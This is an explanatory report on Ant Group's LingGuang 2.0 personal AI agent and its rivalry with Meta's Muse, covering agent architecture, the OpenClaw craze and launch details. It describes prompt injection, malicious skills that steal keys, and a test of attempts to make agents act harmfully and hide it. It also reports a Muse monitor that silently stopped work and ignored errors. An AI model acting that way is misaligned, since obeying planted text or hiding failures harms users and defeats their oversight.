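# Ant Group's LingGuang personal AI agent and its rivalry with Meta's Muse

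## What is a personal AI agent?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person across services such as email, calendars, shops and payment apps, and keeps track of that person's affairs after a conversation ends. Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment app Alipay, released one such agent, LingGuang 2.0, on 27 October 2026. According to TechNode's *Ant launches LingGuang 2.0 AI assistant for ongoing personal tasks* (2026), the new version gave an existing AI assistant persistent memory and the ability to keep managing tasks after the user leaves. Chinese media compared it with Muse, the personal agent Meta had launched in the United States seven weeks earlier.

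Unlike older AI products, a personal agent keeps managing a task after the first request is done. Suppose someone has to be in Shanghai next Tuesday. A chatbot suggests a few flights and leaves the booking to the traveller. A task agent books the flight by opening the airline's site, filling in the passenger's details and, with permission, paying. A personal agent also checks the flight again the following week, finds a four-hour delay, asks the hotel to hold the room and proposes new times for the meetings. *Personal Agent竞赛升温，大厂比拼事务管理能力* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 财经网, uses much the same example and treats the follow-up after a changed flight as part of the agent's job.

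An agent is fairly easy to distinguish from a chatbot because it can take action. According to ABC News's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), a chatbot can help somebody word an email, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) makes the same distinction.

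The line between a task agent and a personal agent is less clear, and depends mostly on how long the work lasts. In *实测蚂蚁灵光2.0* (2026), a reviewer for the technology outlet 智东西 first tested LingGuang on flat-hunting because the search often takes months, longer than a task agent can keep working on it. An ongoing task like this stays open for days or months, and the agent must check it again as things change. But anyone can set a task agent to run every morning, which makes it look a lot like a personal agent, and companies use that label freely.

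### The parts of an agent

Sources list different parts for a personal AI agent. *AI竞争升级，个人Agent添火* (DoNews, 2026) describes a cloud computer, lasting memory and layered permissions as standard. 财经网 lists memory, scheduling, connections to tools and a cloud machine for LingGuang. Neither list includes the language model, presumably because every rival has one.

The language model, a program trained on a vast quantity of text to produce more text, turns a request into steps. Its output can include commands as well as sentences. Ordinary software around the model, called a harness, gives it the user's goal. The model writes a next step, such as a search for Tuesday flights to Shanghai. The harness runs the search and returns the results, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or the agent gets stuck. Model companies commonly charge by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads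 or writes, so every cycle costs money.

A model by itself keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Long-term memory is software that stores information about the user and past tasks, then gives the model the relevant parts later. A traveller who never flies before nine, for example, should have to mention it only once. 财经网 quotes Deng Weihong, an AI professor at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, as saying that memory matters because most one-sentence requests can mean several things, and the user's background helps determine which one is intended.

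Memory is also hard to build well. Early versions of OpenClaw, an agent that people installed on their own computers, remembered only within a session, according to the business site 虎嗅 in *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026). Users had to explain their circumstances again every few days. Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, added a background process that sorts through old material, moves what is worth keeping into long-term storage and records where it came from.

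A model also does nothing until a program calls it. In an agent, that program is the scheduler, which starts the agent at a set time or when something happens, such as the arrival of an email. Each time the agent starts and does some work on an ongoing task is called a run. For the Shanghai trip, a scheduler might start a run twice a day until the eve of departure and every twenty minutes after that. Frequent runs detect a delay sooner but use more tokens, so the best frequency depends partly on cost.

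A personal AI agent can run on a cloud computer. This is a virtual machine, a share of a company's server that software separates from the rest so that it behaves like its own computer, with its own files and browser. It runs whether or not the user's phone is on. ABC News reported that Muse gets a dedicated cloud computer that holds both the agent and the user's data.

Connectors are the official links through which an agent reads from or acts in another service, with the user's permission. Many follow the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, which its introduction compares to a USB-C port. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. Forkast's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* explains that developers previously had to write separate "glue code" for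 each connection. Connecting ten agents to a hundred services that way would take a thousand separate integrations. With a shared standard, an airline can describe its operations once, such as searching flights or changing a seat, and any agent that supports MCP can call them.

While MCP connects an agent to other software, a skill is a packaged set of instructions for doing one kind of job. In the open format Agent Skills, a skill is a folder with one required file, which contains a name, a description and the instructions. The folder can also hold scripts, templates and reference material. A skill for business trips might contain an employer's hotel limits and a script that fills in the expense claim. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced the format in October 2025, and the company made it an open standard that December. Agents load a skill only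 when a job calls for it, so the model doesn't have to read every skill's instructions on every run.

Command-line tools, which are much older than skills or MCP, are programs that a user operates by typing commands. This suits a model whose output is text. OpenClaw relied heavily on these tools. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) describe an agent that runs shell commands, reads and writes local files, executes its own code and installs extensions from an online marketplace. According to 钛媒体's *蚂蚁“灵光”开启小范围内测，新版对标“Meta Muse”*, LingGuang's test version used skills and MCP to send messages in the workplace app DingTalk and to operate smart-home devices.

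The remaining part is authorisation, the user's permission for an agent to read certain data or take certain actions, which the user can limit or withdraw. One errand can need several levels of permission. 财经网 points out that looking up a fare, choosing a flight, placing the order and paying all belong to the same booking but carry different risks. Asking before every step would be safer, but it would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. Zhang Xin, a law professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, warned in the same article that constant confirmation makes a poor product, and that people differ in how much they want an agent to ask. The designer therefore has to decide which changes the existing permission covers. If the traveller approved a 900-yuan fare and the replacement flight costs 1,100 yuan, someone must have decided in advance whether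 the agent may go ahead.

### OpenClaw and the move to the cloud

A personal agent can run on the user's own machine instead of a company's servers, as did OpenClaw, the agent that made the technology famous in China. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released it in November 2025 as free, open-source software. It was a harness without a model. The user picked a model from an AI company, connected email, calendar and messaging apps, and gave the agent orders by chat. *Case Study* (2026), by Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, lists compiling research, drafting emails and coordinating schedules among OpenClaw's everyday uses.

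OpenClaw's logo is a red lobster, so Chinese users called using it "raising a lobster". By March 2026 it was a craze. *‘Raise a lobster’* (Gordon, 2026) describes nearly 1,000 people, including students and retirees, queuing outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have the company's engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. One district of the city offered grants of up to 10 million yuan ($1.4 million) to one-person companies. Engineers charged 500 yuan ($72) to install OpenClaw at customers' homes, and also charged to remove it.

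Setting up OpenClaw meant obtaining access keys and typing configuration commands. According to 凤凰网's *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026), the agent handled fixed routines but often failed when a web page or document changed its layout, and many users spent longer repairing the automation than the chore itself would have taken.

OpenClaw was also expensive to run. *China catches 'lobster fever' as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (Global Voices, 2026) quotes a blogger who said a suitable Mac Mini cost at least 4,300 yuan. Tokens from a cheap Chinese model cost the blogger 30 to 80 yuan a month for very light use, and real work could cost tens or even hundreds of yuan a day. These figures come from one person, who was annoyed by the expense.

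On 10 March, China's national internet emergency centre warned about the risks of AI agents (CGTN, 2026). One was prompt injection, in which somebody plants text in a web page, email or file and an AI system mistakes it for an instruction from its user. The warning also described agents that misread an order and deleted emails, and malicious skills that stole keys or opened a back door into the computer. Individual users could lose photos, chat records and payment details.

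On 22 March, the authorities issued guidelines telling individuals to run OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment such as a virtual machine, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). Keeping such data out would almost rule out using a personal agent, since an agent can't rearrange a trip without access to the user's calendar and bank card.

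How far the craze faded depends somewhat on the measure. On GitHub, where programmers share code, users gave OpenClaw 5,900 new stars (a kind of public bookmark) per day in February and March. 虎嗅 found that by late August the figure was about 800 per week, roughly a fiftieth of the old rate. 快科技's *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026) reports that Google search interest peaked in March and had fallen almost to nothing by July. Neither measure is specific to China, where Google's search engine is blocked. 凤凰网 provides better evidence for China. It reports that interest on WeChat, the country's dominant messaging app, also peaked in March, and that Tencent announced in September that it would close QClaw, its one-click version of OpenClaw, on 24 December 2026. QClaw had drawn several million users within a week of its first test. Tencent cited only a business adjustment and directed users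 to WorkBuddy, its agent for office work.

Enthusiasts still had reasons to run an agent on their own computers. Hermes Agent, an open-source rival to OpenClaw that installs with a single command, was gaining nearly 9,000 GitHub stars a week while OpenClaw gained 800. In April, Anthropic had also stopped letting Claude subscribers use their allowance through OpenClaw, which 虎嗅 says doubled the cost for those affected. That probably mattered more abroad, since Anthropic does not offer Claude in mainland China. The people who left were ordinary users who had wanted something that worked when they opened it.

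A hosted agent runs on a company's servers. Moonshot, a Chinese AI start-up, offers a hosted version of OpenClaw called Kimi Claw, and ByteDance's ArkClaw runs in a browser. The company handles the installation, and the agent keeps working when the user's laptop is asleep. It has no access to the user's hard disk, so it cannot delete files there by mistake. The service also includes the virtual machine that the March guidelines asked individuals to set up themselves.

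Moving an agent to the cloud doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the agent still reads the same web pages. In a test that OpenClaw's developers published with version 2.0, attackers made 272,000 attempts to get an agent to do something harmful and hide it from the user. They succeeded 0.5% of the time when the agent used Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest performer. The choice of model matters as much for a hosted agent as for a home-built one. Users of a hosted agent also have to trust the host with files and passwords that people who ran OpenClaw themselves kept at home.

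### Ant, Alipay, Alibaba and the others

The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba started Alipay in 2004 because buyers and sellers on its shopping site Taobao did not trust each other. Alipay held the buyer's money until the goods arrived. It is now one of the two apps most people in China use to pay for things, by scanning a code in a shop or at a market stall, and it also handles household bills, transport and many other everyday services. Alipay had more than a billion annual users and over 80 million merchants, according to Ant's prospectus for a 2020 share listing that regulators halted.

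Ant Group grew out of Alipay and runs it. Alibaba took a 33% stake in Ant in 2019, but the two are separate companies with their own personal agents. Ant has LingGuang, while Alibaba is building one around Qwen, its family of AI models. Ant brings the payment system and, as DoNews' *中国版Muse来了，灵光让蚂蚁生态有了新的打开方式* (2026) stresses, the merchants and daily services that Alipay already connects. It had begun to adapt these for AI before LingGuang 2.0. In September 2025 Alipay introduced AI付 ("AI Pay"), first in the ordering assistant of the coffee chain Luckin, where a customer could order, confirm their identity and pay without leaving the chat.

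Meta, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, makes Muse. ByteDance owns TikTok and runs Doubao, a chatbot that had 315 million users in March 2026, according to a count Gordon cites. Tencent owns WeChat, which hosts much of Chinese social life, but its chatbot Yuanbao had only 109 million users in the same count. Baidu runs China's leading search engine and also held lobster-installing events.

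Each of these companies has different data about its users, which affects what its agent can do. Tang Daosheng, who heads Tencent's cloud business, told 财经网 that matching Muse depends largely on whether an agent gets enough context about the user. Alipay has records of its users' spending, so an agent with permission to look may find the flight, hotel and taxi from a business trip in one bill, if the traveller paid for them through Alipay.

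## What was LingGuang, and what did Ant Group test in October 2026?

Ant Group launched LingGuang on 18 November 2025 as an assistant that could answer questions with charts, maps, 3D models and small working programs as well as text. It was briefly among the ten most used AI apps in China. The version Ant tested in October 2026 has the same name but is meant to manage users' affairs, which the first version did not do.

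### LingGuang 1.0

LingGuang 1.0 attracted attention mostly for its flash apps (闪应用). A user typed a sentence asking for a fitness tracker or a trip planner, for example, and LingGuang wrote the program and ran it inside the chat. Ant said this took as little as 30 seconds. The user could then edit, save or share the app. Another feature, AGI Camera (灵光开眼), recognised what the user pointed the phone at, including moving scenes, and could edit images and video on command. LingGuang also illustrated its answers to ordinary questions. Ant's examples included a 3D Tyrannosaurus rex and an animation of quantum entanglement.

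Much of this relied on the model's ability to write code. LingGuang split a question into parts, worked on them in parallel and generated a small interactive page for the phone to display. KrASIA's *Ant Group launches LingGuang, a multimodal AI assistant*, adapted from a report by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, explains that this was hard because a short instruction such as "create a centered blue button" may take dozens or hundreds of characters of code, and more code means more computation and a longer wait. When 36Kr asked how to make sweet-and-sour ribs, LingGuang took only seconds to produce a card with a picture of the dish, diagrams and step-by-step instructions.

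Ant approved the project in March 2025, two months after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model. Ant's chief technology officer, He Zhengyu, told 36Kr that the release had filled him with "excitement, urgency, and shame". Ant then brought its researchers, engineers and product staff together in a new team called Inclusion AI. The team bet on coding, although models were still poor at writing a whole app from one instruction when the project was approved. It left out extensive reasoning features because, product lead Cai Wei said, DeepSeek already did those extremely well.

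He Zhengyu called LingGuang an efficiency tool rather than a universal assistant, and did not want it to compete with ByteDance's Doubao as a chat companion. He modeled his approach on the QR code, which Ant had not invented but had spread across China by building it into payments. The team next planned a marketplace where people could publish mini apps and use each other's. Neither he nor Cai spoke of an assistant that would keep track of a user's affairs for months.

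Global Times' *China launches AI ETFs as Singapore drops Meta model for Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that LingGuang had 200,000 downloads on its first day, 500,000 within two days and 1 million within four. Caixin's *Alibaba, Ant Race to Catch Rivals in China's AI App Boom* (2025) puts the total at 2 million after six days. Caixin also mentions the "aggressive marketing campaigns" behind LingGuang and Alibaba's Qwen app. Qwen had opened for public testing one day before LingGuang's launch and passed 10 million downloads within a week. He Zhengyu told 36Kr that the two teams had not coordinated and that the timing was a coincidence.

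There is much less evidence on how many people kept using LingGuang. In a November 2026 article republished by 虎嗅, the WeChat account AI故事计划 wrote that LingGuang had once ranked in the top ten AI apps by monthly active users but fell off the list in March 2026. The account didn't name the list or give a number of users. LingGuang could have dropped out without losing users if other apps grew faster, which may be part of what happened, since Doubao, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao were all competing for users over the Chinese New Year holiday in February. The account also counted Ant among the companies that still lacked a general AI assistant people remembered, even though Ant's health assistant, 阿福, had passed 100 million users.

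### The October test

Sina Tech, the technology desk of the Chinese web portal Sina, reported on the new version on Sunday 11 October 2026. The financial news site 华尔街见闻 relayed the report at 13:57 that day, and 钛媒体 carried a fuller version in the evening. According to these reports, Ant had recently begun a small internal test of a new LingGuang that 对标 ("benchmarks against") Muse. The verb can describe a direct rival or just the standard that a product aims for.

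Most of the other details probably came from one unnamed person close to the project. This person said that preparations had started about six months earlier, that the team had gone through several versions, and that Ant planned to open the new one fully that month. They described the upgrade as a move from an assistant that chats and generates apps to a personal agent that has long-term memory and advances tasks on its own initiative. TechNode's *Ant Group tests personal-agent upgrade for its LingGuang AI assistant* (2026) attributes the timing to "people close to the project", but the Chinese versions continue with 该人士 ("that person"), which suggests a single source.

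The report also listed three test cases, introduced only by 据悉, roughly "reportedly":

- watching for unusual market moves on behalf of office workers
- managing check-ins on DingTalk for parents
- replanning a trip when a flight is delayed or a tourist site limits entry

According to the report, these all take a long time, involve many variables and are hard for an ordinary person to monitor.

On Monday 12 October, Ant replied to the newswire 财联社 that LingGuang had recently had a feature upgrade and that everything was still in extremely small-scale internal testing. 财联社 wrote in its headline that the new version "may" be a match for Muse. A few hours later, 魏 and 鲁 (2026) reported a second reply in *蚂蚁旗下AI产品“灵光”新版开启小范围内测*, published in the newspaper 北京商报. Ant said that the product was still in small-scale internal testing and gave thanks for the interest. The two reporters made the comparison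 with Muse in their own words, without the "may".

Ant had confirmed an upgrade and a small test, but had neither confirmed nor denied the comparison with Muse, the six months of preparation, the October opening or the test cases.

People had already been trying the new version for at least two weeks. DoNews describes a trial user who connected LingGuang to a mailbox and asked for a daily summary. On 27 September, the agent found that the user's bank had charged a 300-yuan annual credit-card fee on 1 September. It suggested checking whether the user qualified for a waiver, and the user contacted the bank. Another trial user uploaded screenshots of memberships, and LingGuang pointed out an unclaimed music-service benefit and a video subscription that would expire in a week. Both examples are successes reported in an article published the day after the release, so they are weak evidence of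 how often the test version made mistakes.

### The release of LingGuang 2.0

Ant released LingGuang 2.0 on Tuesday 27 October, within the month Sina Tech's source had given. The news outlet 紫牛新闻 published a long account at 11:07 that morning. 财经网's *蚂蚁灵光2.0全新升级“能管事的AI助理* (2026) followed in the early afternoon with several of the same sentences. Both almost certainly drew on a press release from Ant.

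The main claim in that text is that LingGuang 2.0 doesn't need the user to spot a problem and ask for help, as older assistants do. With permission, it looks through the information and services the user has connected, identifies possible needs, and starts monitoring or following up by itself. The text also calls LingGuang a general AI assistant, which is close to what He Zhengyu had said a year earlier it was not trying to be.

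The release settled some of what Sina Tech had reported:

| Reported on 11 October | Source given then | Ant's position by 27 October |
|---|---|---|
| Small test of a new version | None | Confirmed on 12 October |
| Full opening in October | One person close to the project | Released on 27 October |
| Long-term memory and tasks that continue without prompting | The same person | In the release text |
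| Use of MCP, DingTalk and smart-home devices | The same person | In the release text |
| About six months of preparation and several versions | The same person | Not confirmed |
| Three test cases | None | Partly matched by the examples in the release text |
| A match for Muse | None | Not in the release text |

The unnamed person was right about everything that could be checked against the release. This makes the claim about six months of preparation more believable but doesn't prove it.

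The examples in Ant's release are much easier than the test cases. In the reported test, LingGuang replanned a trip after a delay, while in the release it tracks the price of a flight or hotel the user has already booked and sends an alert if the price drops. For that, the agent only has to compare two numbers and doesn't have to change any bookings.

The school example also changed. In the test, it was managing check-ins, which could mean anything from reminding a parent to submitting something on the child's behalf. According to the more specific release text, LingGuang reads teachers' notices in a DingTalk class group, picks out what the parent has to do, and can help with follow-up work such as formatting a document.

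The release examples don't mention market moves, but the feature seems to exist, since 智东西 published a screenshot of version 2.0 checking the gold price every hour. The omission therefore doesn't show that Ant removed the function, and may only reflect which uses Ant wanted to advertise.

The most prominent addition is a review of the user's Alipay bills. With permission, LingGuang checks them for automatic renewals the user may have forgotten and suggests ways to save money. This suits Ant better than any of the three test cases because Ant already has the spending records. The release text also mentions pet care, children's vaccinations, family anniversaries and vehicle inspections, which all recur on schedules that people tend to forget.

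Nearly all of these uses end with a message to the user, who then decides what to do. AI故事计划 tested version 2.0 and found that it could not directly complete an Alipay payment or a Taobao purchase. Users had nonetheless given it more than 3 million tasks to manage by 11 November, according to Ant's figures in 吴 (2026), *灵光2.0上线两周，累计托管事务量突破300万*.

LingGuang passed 2 million downloads within six days of its original launch, as Caixin reported in November 2025, but some coverage of version 2.0 repeats the figure as if it were new. 程 (2026), in *实测从一问一答到自主代办，个人智能体开启AI新竞争周期*, published in the newspaper 新京报 on 29 October, wrote in one sentence that Ant had released LingGuang 2.0 on 27 October and that the product had passed 2 million downloads within six days of launch. Version 2.0 was only two days old at the time. The mistake probably began with Ant's release text, which repeats the old figure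 in a background paragraph about the original launch. 智东西 correctly attributes the figure to version 1.0.

### The comparison with Muse

Sina Tech's 11 October report is the earliest known to call LingGuang a match for Muse. The comparison is unattributed in the relayed versions, so it could have come from the person close to the project or from the reporter.

Ant's release text never names Muse, but AI故事计划 wrote that Ant's official publicity had positioned version 2.0 against it, so Ant may have made the comparison elsewhere, for example in material for reviewers. Some reviewers seem to have had the app early. 爱范儿's *中国版Muse能管事！我把宠物保单、双11算价和周末旅行全交给了灵光2.0* (2026) came out at 13:02 on release day, less than two hours after 紫牛新闻's account, and already included tests with a pet insurance policy, shopping prices and a weekend trip. Its headline called LingGuang the "Chinese version of Muse",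 a phrase DoNews also used the next day. 智东西 instead called it a "sinicised Muse", reasoning that Ant had adapted the idea to the services Chinese people use. The shared phrase could have come from an Ant briefing, but it was also an obvious headline because Muse had topped the free chart in Apple's US App Store in September.

In May 2026, four months before Meta launched its Muse agent, CnTechPost's *Ant Group builds new AI product Muse* relayed a Chinese report that Ant was developing its own tool called Muse for generating ideas and creative content. The description doesn't resemble LingGuang 2.0.

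Ant started building its agent around mid-April, six months before 11 October, so it wasn't responding to Meta's launch of Muse on 8 September. In April, Meta released Muse Spark, a language model, which Fortune (2026) covered on the 8th. Ant could still have been reacting to Meta's plans. When Meta updated the model on 2 September, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that the improvements would help with the personal agents Mark Zuckerberg had discussed on earnings calls (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, 2026).

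But Ant also had domestic reasons. The OpenClaw craze had peaked in March, the same month LingGuang dropped out of the top ten. ByteDance reportedly started its own personal agent project, Spell, in April as well. The craze seems a likelier trigger for both projects than an American product that nobody could use yet, although this is a guess from the timing.

The April date also comes from a single person close to the project, who may have wanted to show that Ant had not rushed out a copy. Even if the date is right, Muse could have influenced the product later, since Ant had seven weeks between the two launches to change the examples, the publicity or the release date.

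## What is Meta's Muse, and how does it work?

Muse is a personal agent that people use through chat. Meta opened it in the United States on 8 September 2026 as an app for iPhone and Android, on the website muse.ai and inside WhatsApp. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, presents it as the first personal agent built for everyone. Reuters reporter Katie Paul wrote on launch day that Meta had modelled Muse on OpenClaw, which could already do much of the same work for people willing to install it. Muse's main advantage was that people could use it without technical knowledge.

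Meta uses the name Muse for several products. Muse on its own means the AI agent, which Meta's staff called Hatch before the launch. Muse Spark is the language model inside the agent, Muse Code is a tool for programmers, and Muse Charm is a planned pocket-sized device.

Zuckerberg had described the idea four weeks earlier in a long essay on "personal superintelligence". Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that Zuckerberg imagined an agent working around the clock in every part of life, including sleep, weight training and baking cookies with a daughter. The agent Meta released is a more ordinary assistant that sends emails, books travel and fills in forms.

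### The model and its computer

Muse Spark, the model inside Muse, works out the steps needed to carry out a user's request. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes the first version as a model that handles text and images, uses tools and can coordinate several agents. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the September update was better at coding and at agentic tasks, which take many steps and need tools. Muse's launch announcement doesn't give the model's version number, but it calls the model Meta's most capable to date, so the version was almost certainly 1.3.

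Muse carries out these steps on the user's cloud computer, which Reece (2026) describes in *Muse's mission* as an 8 GB server. Reece quotes the technology blogger John Gruber, who called the arrangement technically groundbreaking. The server keeps its files between sessions, so Muse can leave a job half finished and return to it the next day. Reece points out that OpenAI's ChatGPT Work also came with an 8 GB server. He thinks hardly anyone knew this, partly because the "Work" label doesn't suit the personal errands people want an agent for.

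Muse can reach other services from this machine through connectors. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union* (Vegvari, 2026) reports that these services include Gmail, Google Calendar, Outlook, Spotify and Meta's own social networks. The user chooses which services to connect and how much Muse may do in each. For example, the user can let Muse read email but not send it.

If a service has no connector, Muse can open its website in a browser on Muse's cloud computer and fill in the forms there. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, the user can see this browser. The user can also stop Muse and take over, for instance if it is about to pick the wrong date. The browser lets Muse work with businesses that have no arrangement with Meta, but it also makes Muse depend on how each website works.

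*Meta rolls out consumer AI agent in Singapore* (Koh, 2026) describes a test by Singapore's Straits Times in which Muse easily reserved a restaurant table but couldn't cancel it, because it tried to log in to an account that did not exist on the booking site Chope. Muse also recommended a restaurant that had recently closed, since Google still listed it as open. A more capable model might have found another way to cancel the table, but it would have had more trouble with the outdated listing.

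What Muse can do for someone depends partly on where that person shops, banks and travels, because some businesses don't want agents on their websites. Koh names Amazon, JPMorgan Chase, Delta Air Lines and the American rail company Amtrak among those that block agents from other companies, for security and commercial reasons. The restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios. Walmart, by contrast, plans to let customers create separate profiles for their agents.

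### Memory, suggestions and work in the background

Muse remembers facts from earlier conversations, including those the user mentioned only once, and the user can tell it to forget them. It also uses this information to make unprompted suggestions. During the Straits Times test, it followed the weather forecast and sent reminders to take an umbrella. It found an overseas trip in the reporter's iPhone calendar and pointed out the visa rules for business travellers and the digital arrival card the reporter would need.

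The visa reminder is better evidence of a personal agent than the rain alert, which many weather apps already provide. Muse had to identify the trip, connect it with the destination's entry rules and infer that the reporter might not have thought of them. It could do this only because the reporter had given it access to the calendar.

Unprompted suggestions can also be a nuisance. *Extended musings on Meta Muse* (Bell, 2026), written for the design magazine Wallpaper* after a couple of weeks with the agent, reports a general view that Muse sometimes intrudes on conversations, is extremely deferential and creates busywork. Bell doesn't say whose view this is, and he is openly suspicious of Meta. But an agent that tries to anticipate needs will sometimes guess wrong, and LingGuang could have the same problem.

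Muse keeps working on longer tasks after the user closes the app. It contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval, such as before it sends an email or buys something. Meta's examples include getting a better price for a used car, lowering a bill and adjusting a training plan as the user's life changes. The car sale is the most ambitious of these because buyers may take days to reply, some will make low offers, and Muse has to negotiate without agreeing to a price that the owner would refuse. Meta says that Muse can negotiate, but gives no figures for how often it gets a better deal.

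### From a saved recipe to a dinner party

In one of Meta's examples, a user has saved an Instagram reel (a short video) that contains a recipe. Muse turns the recipe into a grocery list, suggests a menu for a dinner party and remembers the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Meta describes the example in a single sentence, so some of these steps are inferred from how the agent works.

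The user first has to connect Instagram so that Muse can find the reel. Some ingredients may appear only on screen, where a text-only model would miss them. Muse Spark can also interpret images, so it can combine what is on screen with the caption and write out a list.

Muse then plans the rest of the meal. Suppose the recipe is for lamb stew, and the user mentioned a few weeks ago that one of the guests had stopped eating meat. That fact should be in Muse's long-term memory, and Muse has to recognise that it matters now, even though the user hasn't mentioned it in this conversation. It could suggest a second main course and add the ingredients to the grocery list. In Meta's version, Muse checks dietary needs just before sending the invitations, but it would be better to check before anyone buys the lamb.

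Finally, Muse drafts the invitations. Sending an email counts as a sensitive action, so Muse first asks for approval, which also lets the user catch a missing guest or a forgotten allergy. Ordering the groceries would need approval too. Sentinel, a separate system on the same machine, checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet.

This demonstrates memory well, but the task is fairly easy in that Muse could finish it in a few minutes. It gets harder after the invitations go out, when one guest cancels, another asks to bring a friend who can't eat gluten, and the menu and shopping list have to change again. An agent that keeps managing the dinner party through the evening itself is much more useful than one that stops at the invitations, but it also has many more chances to make a mistake.

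The example also uses a record of what people save on Instagram, which Meta has and its rivals lack, much as LingGuang's review of bills depends on Alipay.

### The delay and the employee tests

Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, told Reuters that the company had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure. If so, Meta probably had an agent close to release at about the time Ant reportedly started work on LingGuang 2.0. Shah said the extra work had allowed Muse to "hit the minimum bar" for public release, but that it was impossible to promise it would never make a mistake.

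Employees were still reporting mixed results in the week of the launch, according to internal posts that Reuters saw. One person found Muse so helpful with travel arrangements that it became "the third participant" on a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Others reported serious security flaws, including a safeguard failure that exposed personal data. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, complained that he kept getting logged out, sometimes several times within a few minutes.

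Another employee asked Muse to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. It stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without telling the employee. At times it also turned off the monitoring for no reason the employee could see.

This failure matters more than the others for judging a personal agent, because the main thing such an agent adds is following something while the user is away. A user can see a chatbot's wrong answer and question it. When a ticket monitor stops without warning, the user sees the same thing as if no tickets had come up. They may find out only after the concert has sold out, and until then they have less reason to check for themselves than they would without the agent.

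These few posts by individual employees don't show how often Muse fails. The honeymoon task succeeded over three weeks, while the ticket monitor failed within minutes, so the length of a task was not the only factor. Tickets may have been harder because the agent had to check the page constantly, whereas a traveller can usually wait an hour for an answer about a hotel. Meta did not respond when Reuters asked about the incidents.

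### Prices and the plan to make money

Muse is free up to a usage limit, which Koh describes as weekly. In the United States, people who want more can pay $20 or $100 a month. Alexandr Wang told Axios that the free version should be enough for the vast majority of users, and that subscriptions from the heaviest users help cover the cost of computing.

Meta makes most of its money from advertising, but Muse carries no adverts, and the company says it does not share users' conversations with its advertising systems. According to a passage Reece quotes, Zuckerberg said at the Meta Connect conference in September that Muse would be free for "a huge number of tokens" and that Meta expected to profit over time from a small fee on transactions. Meta would then earn money when Muse books a hotel or buys a pair of shoes.

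Reece welcomes the change because advertising rewards a company for keeping people on the screen. But a fee on transactions gives Meta a reason to have Muse recommend a purchase when it would be better to buy nothing, or recommend a shop that pays Meta over a cheaper one that doesn't. There is no evidence that Muse does this.

Meta can also afford to wait for the fees, while a small company would find it much harder to give every user a free cloud computer. Meta forecast more than $130 billion of spending on AI chips and other infrastructure in 2026, according to Reuters, and wants income besides adverts to help justify it.

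### New countries and a newer model

Meta launched Muse in Canada on 18 September, according to a report published that day, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* (Blake, 2026). Koh dates both the US and Canadian launches to 8 September, but Blake cites Meta's own post from the 18th, so the later date is almost certainly right for Canada. Meta launched Muse in Japan on 23 October and in Singapore on 28 October, the day after Ant released LingGuang 2.0.

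The Singapore version shows how Meta adapts Muse to a new market. Koh reports that users there will be able to connect the shopping apps Shopee and Lazada, the ride-hailing and payment app Grab, the cashback service ShopBack, and the travel services Singapore Airlines, Agoda, Klook and Trip.com. With these connections, Muse can compare fares or order the groceries for a particular meal without navigating a shop's website. According to CNA's *Meta launches Muse AI agent in Singapore* (2026), some connector features would arrive gradually after the launch. Paid plans in Singapore cost between $22 and $139, presumably in Singapore dollars.

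Muse reached the United Kingdom in late November. Clifton (2026), in *Meta's AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, called it the first AI agent from a Big Tech company there and expected regulators to watch it carefully. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the European Union launch on 7 December and suggested using Muse for a ski weekend in the French Alps or clothes from saved Instagram reels. A week earlier, the European Commission had confirmed that it knew of the plan. The Commission has not designated Muse as a core platform service under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that places extra duties on the largest technology platforms. However, Vegvari reports that Meta and the Commission are still discussing the company's wider compliance with European rules.

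Meta has also prepared a stronger model. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published on 12 October, introduces a model that will "soon" power parts of the agent, starting with paying subscribers. Meta plans to use it later to develop specialised models for everyone. The company emphasises two abilities:

- *Active Memory* is the ability to carry important information about a person across conversations and retrieve it when it becomes relevant, as with the guest who no longer eats meat.
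- *Active Focus* is the ability to keep working towards a difficult goal, try another approach when one fails and ask the user when something is unclear.

Active Focus may not fix the problem for the employee whose ticket monitor stopped checking. A better model should help if the model itself ended the checks. But if the scheduler failed to start the next run, Meta would have to repair the software around the model. The employee's account fits either explanation.

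### Why Chinese companies took notice

*What Meta Got Right With Muse* (Polat, 2026) reports that Muse had been at the top of the US App Store for some time by 2 October, and includes a picture of the chart with Muse above ChatGPT. By 9 November, Muse had passed 11 million users in the United States and Canada, according to *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026). An App Store ranking mostly reflects new downloads, so it is much better evidence that people wanted to try a personal agent than that they kept using one. Siegler (2026) raised the question of whether people would keep using Muse in *Meta's Amusing Muse*, a review written eight days after the launch that called the product "pretty great".

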